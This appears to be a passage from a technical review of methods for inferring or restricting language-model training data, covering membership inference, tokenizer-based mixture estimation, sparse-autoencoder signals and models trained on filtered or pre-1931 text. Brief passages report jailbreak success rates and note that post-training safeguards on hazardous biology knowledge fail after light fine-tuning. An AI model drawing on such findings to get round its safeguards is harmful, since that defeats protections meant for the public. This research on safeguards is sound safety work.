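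Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN he had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into a private Claude account.

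Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. He suggests that information about his research might have reached the model through training, or that Anthropic's scientists might have contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

A third possibility is that both groups found the same pattern independently. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that research groups often converge on the same result. The DNA sequences were public, so anyone who looked closely at that part of the viral genome could have noticed the repeats. Finkelstein also noted that four of the six authors on Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, which gives Mestre's second explanation some support.

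Claude's literature search couldn't have distinguished between these explanations. It could have refuted the claim of novelty by finding a published description, but it couldn't have found a private dissertation draft. If Mestre's account of his research is right, the finding was new to the published literature but not to science. Whether it was new to Claude remains unknown.

Anthropic could investigate the first explanation by searching Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts or close matches. Finding them would show that Claude had been exposed to the work, but not that the exposure led to the discovery. The second explanation is easier to test because it concerns a single 21-hour search. A complete record of what the scientists told Claude and how they chose among its reports would show how much direction they gave.

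## Inferring the training data from the model

Anthropic can search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts, but outsiders can't. For most commercial models, they can only try to infer what the training data contained by studying the model itself. They can examine the probabilities it assigns to text, how it splits words into tokens, what it writes without a prompt, and its internal activity.

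### Testing for a single text

*Membership inference* is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It requires the text and the probability the model assigns to each token, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model.

The simplest method is the loss test. Training makes the actual next token more probable, so a text from the training data should get higher probabilities than it otherwise would. For a text of N tokens, the test computes

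score = (1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

and counts the text as a "member" of the training data if the score is above a threshold.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant called Min-K%, which averages over only the k per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The experiments used k = 20. The method is based on the hypothesis that an unseen text is more likely than a text from the training data to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

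A model might give eight tokens in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.5 each, and the other two 0.01 and 0.04. If training on the sentence raised those two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the loss test's score would rise from −1.34 to −0.95. The Min-K% score, based only on the two least likely tokens, would rise from −3.91 to −1.96.

But an evaluator sees only one of the two scores, and a high score may just mean that the text is predictable. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data. The usual remedy is to train a reference model on similar data that excludes the text, then use it to measure how predictable the text is to a model that hasn't seen it. Shi and colleagues ruled this out for pretraining because the training distribution is usually unavailable and a reference model would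 take too much compute to train.

### Evaluations that a blind classifier can pass

To measure how well these methods work, researchers need some texts they know were in the training data and some they know were not. For their WikiMIA dataset, Shi and colleagues used 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and 394 pages created after the start of 2023 as non-members. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

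Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a method can do well on such a dataset without learning anything from the model. They built "blind" classifiers, which look only at the texts and never use the model. These did better than the best published method on all eight evaluation datasets they examined:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
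|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
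| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The classifiers are very simple. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text is before 2023 finds 52.3 per cent of the members, and a classifier based on word counts finds nearly all of them. For one of the arXiv datasets, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022. Project Gutenberg had changed the format of the preface it adds to its books, including the ending of a link from .htm to .html, so the formatting alone revealed many members.

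Some of the margins are tiny, and the published methods may still extract some information from the models. But these datasets can't show whether they do.

Shi and colleagues reported what they considered strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books from a collection called Books3. They set their threshold for flagging an excerpt using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. For nearly 90 per cent of 100 Books3 titles, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts. But a method that only distinguished older books from new ones would have flagged them too. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did.

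Min-K% also did almost as well on paraphrased WikiMIA pages as on the originals. The same objection applies to this result as possible evidence that Min-K% can detect semantic duplicates, because a paraphrase of a page about a 2023 event is still about a 2023 event.

A fair evaluation is easy with a maze generator, because the 1,000 mazes held back from training are non-members that differ from the other 9,000 only by chance. Nobody can rerun the process that produced web text, so researchers have to collect non-members afterwards, just as Davydov and colleagues had to find human writing to calibrate their novelty scores. Texts collected this way can differ detectably from the training data even when they are only a month newer. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a term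 from a conference template. The lack of a reference distribution therefore makes it harder both to interpret a text's score and to check whether the method works.

Researchers still use the flawed datasets. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another detection method, evaluates it partly on WikiMIA.

### Random splits and coin flips

Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers set some text aside at random. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, has an official test set. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues tried to distinguish this test set from the training set using membership inference on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and did barely better than chance. They attributed this to the size of the corpus, which the models saw only about once, and to near-duplicates that make members and non-members harder to tell apart.

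Removing near-duplicates can itself create a difference between the training and test data. If a developer removes them only from the training data, the test data will contain more repetition. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the order of training. It takes a Pythia model at step 97,000 and counts text used in training before that step as members and text used after it as non-members. Both groups come from the same distribution because the developers had shuffled the data.

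On this split, the blind classifiers had AUCs from 0.490 to 0.505. Six published methods, including the loss test and Min-K%, had AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the evaluation could have missed a very small effect.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect with a randomised experiment. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how predictable they were to a model before the experiment. They flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, changing only the data that the inserted documents replaced. The model from the Allen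 Institute's original run served as a nearly perfect reference.

Across the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents inserted only once, training on a document raised the probability of each token by about 2.2 per cent on average, relative to its partner. This effect was clear across the group but varied too much between documents to identify many of them. Without the reference model, the loss test had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527. Comparing each document's score with its score under the reference model raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, this found only 3.8 per cent of members.

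If 200 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 998 others. The test was better at detecting documents that appeared repeatedly. It found about 79 per cent of arXiv papers inserted eight times, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Setting a separate threshold for each source also improved detection of short forum posts, and the test then found 52 per cent of those inserted once.

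Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to run one of the strongest known membership inference attacks on language models with up to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts from the training data (members) with texts from outside it (non-members) by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and text quality. None of the 18 methods it tested averaged an AUC above 0.68 across OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Curated mathematics was the easiest material to detect. But Banaei and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't match texts by difficulty, so some of the advantage over chance may come from members being easier to predict even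 for a model that hasn't trained on them. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42.

Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues' method would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the inserted documents were in the training data. For the same chance, it would need 14 pairs if the reference were a separate official run on the same data in a different order, and 87 if the reference were the model from before midtraining, which anyone can download.

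This could be useful for benchmarks, since evaluators usually want to know whether a whole test set leaked. A benchmark's developer could write twice as many questions as needed, publish a random half, and keep the rest unpublished as non-members. That would allow the same fair comparison that a task generator provides, though only for this set of questions. Evaluators would still need a suitable reference model.

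Banaei and colleagues also found that documents the model had not been trained on became more probable. Most of the inserted text was arXiv papers, and held-out arXiv papers gained about 4.3 per cent in probability per token. Inserted arXiv papers gained about 2.3 per cent more from being in the training data themselves. Similar papers thus appear to have mattered more than the paper itself, although hardware differences between the runs could explain part of the shift. An evaluator who knew that a text was absent from training would still not know how much the model had learned from similar texts.

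### Estimating the data mixture from the tokenizer

Evaluators may also want to know what kinds of text the training data contained. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate this from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many developers who keep their models private still publish the tokenizers so that customers can estimate the cost of their requests.

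Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent adjacent pair in its training text into a new token. It then recounts and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published list of merges therefore records the most frequent pair at every step.

Each merge restricts the possible mixtures. Suppose the text is a mixture of English, with share α, and Python code. Per 1,000 characters, the pair "th" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in Python, while a double space occurs twice in English and 40 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, then

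2α + 40(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 5(1 − α)

so α can't exceed about 56 per cent. Later merges add further limits, some of them in the other direction. Hayase and colleagues obtain the counts from sample texts for each category and recount after every merge. A linear program then finds the shares that violate these inequalities as little as possible, since sample texts never match the original data exactly.

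The method was tested on tokenizers trained on mixtures with known proportions. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guesses. The error was larger, about 1.3 points, for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers, because these share most of their vocabulary.

The sample texts have to resemble the tokenizer's training text. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but sampled from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from 0.015 to about 1.7 points. The estimates are still accurate enough to show roughly how multilingual a tokenizer's data was. The researchers estimate that 39 per cent of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 63 per cent of the training text for GPT-3.5's was code.

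A larger problem is that developers may train the tokenizer and the model on different data. Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1 per cent of the text used to train the tokenizer of LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, and web pages only 11.3 per cent. Meta reported that the model's own training data was 4.5 per cent books and 82 per cent web pages. The researchers suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate mixture with more books.

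Developers also reuse tokenizers, so a tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. The first OLMo model took its tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the Pile, although OLMo itself was trained on a different corpus. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5. Even when the two datasets match, someone has to choose the categories in advance. The method works best for categories with distinctive character sequences, such as languages. Two kinds of reasoning problem written in similar English might be almost impossible to separate.

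### Sampling from an empty prompt

An evaluator can also sample documents from the pretrained model itself. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for a whole document, and the pretraining loss is lowest when these probabilities match the distribution of documents in training. If a model matched this distribution perfectly, generating text from an empty prompt would draw new documents from it. An evaluator could generate 10,000 documents, sort them by topic and estimate each topic's share of the training data.

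In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 language models using minimal prompts that suggested no topic. The models wrote about a wide range of subjects, but each family strongly favoured some of them. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, 27.1 per cent of outputs were about programming and 24.6 per cent about mathematics. Llama models wrote literary text most often, at 9.1 per cent of their output, and Qwen models frequently wrote multiple-choice questions.

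These shares are unlikely to match the pretraining data. Many outputs degenerated into repeated phrases, which training documents rarely do. Each generated token also becomes part of the context for the next, so an early mistake can lead the model into text unlike any real document. The sampling settings also affect the shares, because a low temperature (less random sampling) makes common continuations even more common.

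Post-training distorts the sample further, because it no longer teaches the model to match the frequency of documents. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

p_after(x) ∝ p_before(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for an output x, and β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If this multiplied the weight of mathematical outputs by 20 and left everything else unchanged, mathematics would rise from 2 per cent of samples to 29 per cent. In practice, post-training mostly rewards answers to specific requests, so its effect on an empty prompt is a side effect and hard to predict. GPT-OSS is a post-trained reasoning model, and its frequent mathematics and code may reflect what its developers rewarded more than what it read.

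Researchers could measure these distortions on Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They could sample from the model before and after post-training, sort the outputs with the topic and format classifiers that Wettig and colleagues built, and compare the share of each topic and format with its share in the published corpus. If the samples from the pretrained version matched reasonably well, that would give some support for using the method on pretrained models whose data is secret. For a model available only after post-training, the comparison would mainly show how large the error can be.

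### Internal signals of unfamiliar input

The model's internal activity might also show whether an input is unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues look for such a signal with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into separate features. If x is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one token, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

W, b and D are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in z is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those strengths. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activity accurately while using few features. The researchers expected unfamiliar inputs to need more features, produce larger reconstruction errors, or both.

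The TinyStories experiment used a model with 25 million parameters and an autoencoder that turns 512 numbers into 4,096 features. The model's training data almost certainly contains no spelling mistakes. The model reads text one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the tokenizer splits a word. As the researchers misspelt more words, the number of active features rose almost steadily, and it was nearly 30 per cent higher when every word contained a typo.

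They also combine the two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and p_i is how often feature i is active there. A feature active 1 per cent of the time has a weight of 4.6, while one active half the time has a weight of zero. Adding typos to half the words raised the mean score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped substantially with those for clean text, so the score can't reliably identify a single mildly unusual passage.

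The score seems to partly reflect what the model has yet to learn. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on misspelt stories, training on those with high scores reduced its final error by over 3 per cent more than training on the lowest-scoring tenth.

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data is not public. When they misspelt 5 per cent of the words in MMLU questions, its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, and more typos activated more features. Web text is full of typos, so Llama's pretraining data almost certainly contains many. The extra features show that the model processes misspelt questions differently, but not that misspellings lie outside its training distribution.

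The autoencoder for Llama also learned from a collection of about a million chatbot conversations, not from Llama's pretraining data. The values of p_i and s therefore describe what is usual in those conversations. A sixteenth-century recipe could score as unusual even if the pretraining data contained thousands like it. This problem didn't arise in the TinyStories experiment, where the model and the autoencoder learned from the same text.

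Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, gave a similar result. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of 100 selected features, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference was expected because the researchers chose features that correlated with success, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. Fine-tuning based on the autoencoder's features cut the success rate on new prompts from 46 to 7 per cent. The signal is useful in practice, but it may reflect gaps in safety training and doesn't necessarily depend on what was in the pretraining data.

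There is also little agreement about what an internal measure of unfamiliarity should track. On stories with typos in a fifth of the words, the energy score had almost no correlation with two established measures, entropy and Mahalanobis distance. If all three measured distance from the training data well, their scores should have been much more strongly correlated. A stronger test would be to train an autoencoder on a sample of an open-data model's own corpus, then check whether the autoencoder's scores rise as inputs get further from the nearest training text.

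### Recovering documents but not tasks

Membership inference can currently identify some individual training texts, mainly when they appeared repeatedly in training or when the evaluator has a similar reference model and comparable texts known not to be in the training data. Evaluators can infer the broad proportions of languages and code from the tokenizer if the developer trained it on data like the model's. Unprompted samples give a much rougher estimate of these proportions.

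Even perfect versions of these methods would only reconstruct the distribution over documents, P(d). An evaluator would then be in the same position as someone with Olmo 3's published corpus, who still has no rule K(t | d) for crediting documents to tasks. Of these results, the multiple-choice questions that Qwen models write unprompted come closest to revealing tasks. They suggest that the models trained heavily on such questions, which would help an evaluator worried about training on the test task. But they don't show what else the models learned to do.

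An evaluator can compute the energy score directly for any test question, without using any documents. But the score would probably differ between "What is 23 times 18?" and the same question with a typo, although the task is the same.

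## Training models on deliberately restricted data

Researchers can deliberately leave a kind of material out of the training data and then test the model on it, rather than trying to infer what a finished model was trained on. The TinyStories typo test worked this way. Evaluators then have a kind of material that they know the model has not seen, which they normally get only from a task generator. The method doesn't produce a list of the tasks in the training data.

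How sure researchers can be about what the training data leaves out depends on where the data comes from. When a program generates all of it, they know exactly what is missing. When they filter images or text from the web, some unwanted material gets through. When they select documents by date, they rely on library catalogues being right.

### Tasks from part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) has complete control over the training tasks. It studies in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Each task is a list of ten weights, w. The model sees 49 examples, each made up of ten random numbers x and an answer

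y = w · x + noise

and then has to predict the answer to a fiftieth.

Every w has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers picked one point as the pole and drew training tasks evenly from the cap of all tasks within an angle φ of it. With φ = 90° the cap is half the sphere, and with φ = 180° it is the whole sphere. They trained twelve small transformers with φ from 15° to 180° and tested each on tasks from narrow bands at different distances from the pole.

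When φ was below about 120°, a model did well on new tasks inside its cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, it did well at every test angle, even next to the opposite pole. Adding noise to the answers moved this change to about 135°.

These caps cover more of the sphere than their angles suggest, because in ten dimensions most of the surface lies near the equator. A 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of the surface and a 135° cap more than 99 per cent. Training on half the sphere was not enough for good performance on the other half. Even with a 120° cap, tasks in the remaining 6 per cent can still be far from the training tasks. A task at 175°, for example, is 55° from the nearest one. A model that treated that nearest task as the true one would have a mean squared error of about 0.85 (2 − 2 cos 55°), whereas in a later experiment the researchers counted only errors below 0.01 as good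 generalisation.

An ideal Bayesian estimator that used the training distribution as its prior could also do no better than pick the nearest task in the cap, because that prior gives every task outside the cap zero probability. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers beat this estimator outside the cap only because they had failed to match its behaviour. As in the experiments by Reizinger and colleagues, the training distribution alone did not determine how the models generalised.

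The researchers then trained 480 more models, varying both the angle and the number of distinct training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new tasks from the same cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks from that cap only, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled the whole sphere. Testing on an ordinary held-out split could not have revealed this difference, because the split draws its test tasks from the training cap.

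Least squares solves every task on this sphere, so a model that learns this one method can solve them all. Similar transitions also appeared with some nonlinear functions. But no single method solves every task in web text, and nobody knows what would correspond to an angle of 120° there.

### Familiar facts in new contexts

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) leaves some combinations of familiar parts out of the training data. Its artificial language has 100 "facts", each a pair of tokens that belong together, as "France" and "Paris" do. It also has ten templates, which determine the statistical pattern of the filler tokens and the positions of a fact's two tokens. Each training text is one template with one fact inserted.

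The researchers choose which templates each fact appears in during training. At the lowest setting, each fact appears in only one template, so training uses 100 of the 1,000 possible fact-template pairings and holds out 900. At the highest setting, training uses 900 pairings and holds out 100. In the test, a small transformer gets the first half of a text, including the first half of a fact, and has to complete the text.

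Every model eventually performed perfectly on the pairings in its training data. On held-out pairings, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often failed. Depending on how the templates differed, they gave the wrong fact, put it in the wrong place or failed to keep to the pattern of the filler. In some versions of the experiment, further training never fixed these failures in the models trained with the least variety. Models trained with more variety learned more slowly at first but performed better in the end.

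This is a problem for the frequency counts that Kandpal and colleagues used as a proxy. Two facts might each appear in 1,000 documents, one always in the same boilerplate sentence and the other in many kinds of text. Their counts would be equal, but a model could probably recall the second more reliably in a new context. The exact thresholds mean little for real language, since the filler here uses only three tokens. But Behnia and colleagues note that larger studies with synthetic biographies also found better recall when the training text varied more.

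### Removing near copies and whole styles of image

Researchers have to find the unwanted material in web data before they can remove it. Two studies did this for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. Researchers originally used sketches and paintings as out-of-distribution tests for models trained on photographs. CLIP does well on them, but its training images come from the web and include plenty of both.

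*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) removes the training images that most resemble the tests. The researchers started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and added the training photographs from ImageNet, an older labelled dataset. They used ImageNet to decide how close was too close. If s(t, x) is the similarity between the embeddings of a test image t and a training image x, they removed x whenever, for some t,

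s(t, x) > max s(t, z) over all ImageNet training images z

The remaining images were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch.

This filtering removes a sketch of a dog from the training data if the test set contains a similar one, but it leaves sketches of other things. According to the 2023 paper, the researchers didn't remove every sketch because they would have needed a nearly perfect classifier and would have had to decide whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

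*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) attempts this. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, as "renditions" (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or as ambiguous, based mainly on whether they keep fine texture. They trained classifiers on these labels and set strict thresholds, so that 98 per cent of the validation images classified as natural were natural. This left nearly 64 per cent of the 200 million images in the ambiguous group. The researchers trained CLIP on the 57 million natural images and compared it with a model trained on 57 million random LAION images. They also removed images of the wrong style from the tests.

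| Images removed from training | Test | Accuracy without removal | Accuracy after removal | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 million closest to the test | ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% | 89% |
| 5.7 million closest to the test | ImageNet-R (renditions) | 72.9% | 69.5% | 95% |
| All except clearly natural images | Average of seven rendition tests | 39.6% | 17.8% | 45% |

Near copies of test images explain only a little of CLIP's performance. After they were removed from its training data, CLIP still scored 44.8 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers would expect about 14 per cent from a model trained on ImageNet alone with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

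Removing the whole style lowered accuracy much more, and the drop was specific to renditions. On natural images, the restricted model did slightly better than the one trained on random images. Replacing 13 million of its natural training images with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8 per cent.

Whether CLIP generalises to sketches therefore depends on how much related material the researchers remove, just as results on held-out mazes depend on the choice of threshold. The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because the models in the last row were trained on less than a third as much data and evaluated on different tests. The 17.8 per cent may also be slightly too high, because if 2 per cent of the 57 million images were not really natural, the model still trained on about 1.1 million images that should have been excluded.

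The 2024 paper concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. That seems too strong, because an accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, and the paper also reports that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

### Filtering a topic out of web text

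*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removes a hazardous area of biology from a language model's pretraining data to test whether the model would lack that knowledge even if someone tampered with the model after release.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for keywords that a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these keywords, almost 92 per cent of the total, without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier decides which of the others to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

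The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered data and tested them on a public multiple-choice benchmark about the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the full benchmark right, so they used versions with fewer such shortcuts. When the models had to rate each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. When the prompt listed all the options, filtering still lowered the scores, though not as much as the best post-training safeguards did. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

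A model can also score low because it doesn't reveal knowledge it has, so the fine-tuning results are better evidence that the knowledge is absent. The post-training safeguards soon stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which suggests that the safeguards had only suppressed the knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. These models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject itself.

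However, the filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Filtering had removed facts from their memory but left them able to read and use a text on the subject.

One failed experiment raises doubts about what the benchmark measures. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false information about the subject, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose, even though false statements shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts in general, which helped them exploit remaining shortcuts in the test.

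The filter also matched the test unusually well, because its keywords came from documents that the benchmark's developers had compiled. A researcher who wanted to remove a skill such as deductive reasoning would have no comparable list of keywords.

### Training only on old text

Another way to restrict the data is to use only text written before a chosen date. This excludes every later event, invention and benchmark without anyone having to specify them in a filter.

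Telling an ordinary model to ignore information from after a cutoff date is much less reliable than restricting its training data. In the stock market tasks of *ExAnte* (2025), responses from Claude and GPT-4o contained such information in 64 to 84 per cent of cases when the models received only a simple prompt.

Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on dated text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes several other families. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers can test financial and other forecasts with a model that hasn't read the outcome. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and describes such models as "contamination-free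 by construction".

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states the condition formally. For a cutoff τ, the permitted training texts are

{ σ : date(σ) ≤ τ }

and the same rule applies to the texts used for instruction tuning. If the condition holds, a benchmark written in 2021 cannot have leaked into a model from 1930. In practice, date(σ) is whatever the catalogue says.

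Catalogues can misdate books, and a correctly dated book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find anachronisms and filtered their corpus with it, but an earlier version of talkie had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

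*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to their sources. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model called TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes. The model still gave answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from volumes of long-running series. Catalogues may date a whole series by its first volume, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter.

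To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. One instruction-tuned version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6 per cent of the later events. It did so for only 20.3 per cent of the earlier events, which its training data was supposed to cover. If the model recalled leaked events as easily as earlier ones, the 0.6 per cent would imply that about 3 per cent of the later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in far fewer documents, or lower, because some correct answers may have been guesses.

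Modern material can also enter after pretraining. Talkie's developers used Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. They report that an earlier version answered in lists after this training. For TypewriterLM, the researchers allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source text, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

### From small experiments to frontier models

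Frontier models, the most capable current systems, cost too much to retrain for each question of this kind. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers assume when they use cheaper experiments instead. It defines the effect of a change a, such as removing a topic, on an outcome y as

effect = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the training recipe and ∅ means no change. The effect depends on the recipe. Removing renditions cost CLIP about 22 percentage points when it trained on 57 million images, but a developer with a different model and far more data needs to know the effect for its own ψ.

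König and colleagues distinguish internal validity (whether the change caused the effect) from external validity (whether the effect carries over to another recipe). Internal validity is high in the sphere experiment, where the researchers change only the angle. It is lower for old text. According to talkie-lm's model list, *talkie 13b*, talkie has a web-trained twin with the same architecture and training compute, but the twin's data differs in subject matter and quality as well as age. In a separate test, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or 70 per cent after some cleaning. Transcription errors may therefore be partly responsible when talkie does worse than its twin.

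The tests can also favour one model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent.

External validity is the main weakness of small models. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite several findings that such predictions hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same, and restricting the data changes the mixture. They think researchers have to test larger models to establish whether a result holds at a larger scale. The CLIP study tested a limited range of scales. Across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model without renditions kept around 40 per cent of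 the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition tests. It is still a guess that the same would hold for billions of images, or for text.

Experiments with small models may make a data filter seem more effective than it is, because some skills appear only above a certain scale. If a 7-billion-parameter model fails on material its developers left out, a much larger model might still succeed by drawing on related text.

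Fine-tuning a finished model takes less compute than retraining it, but König and colleagues warn that it can change what the experiment measures. Several passes over a small dataset cause more memorisation than a single pass during pretraining. The warning also applies to the experiment in which Spiesberger and colleagues trained models for ten passes over natural-rate duplicates. They said that nobody had tried a true hold-out for language models, and none of the experiments here provides one at frontier scale.

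### Skills without matching documents

Even if a filter removed every document about a skill, a model trained on the remaining text might still have that skill. Levine and colleagues tested this with models trained only on pre-1931 text, which can't have contained any Python if the dates were right. They showed the models a few example Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The models solved a few problems, far fewer than web-trained models did, and improved slowly with scale.

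Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which a model could have learned from old books on mathematics or ciphers. But a model that made small random edits to the examples might also have found the answer in 100 attempts.

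A model may still learn a skill after the documents about it are removed from its training data. Researchers who study generalisation would count this as a success, but if a developer removed the documents to make the model safer, it means the filter failed.

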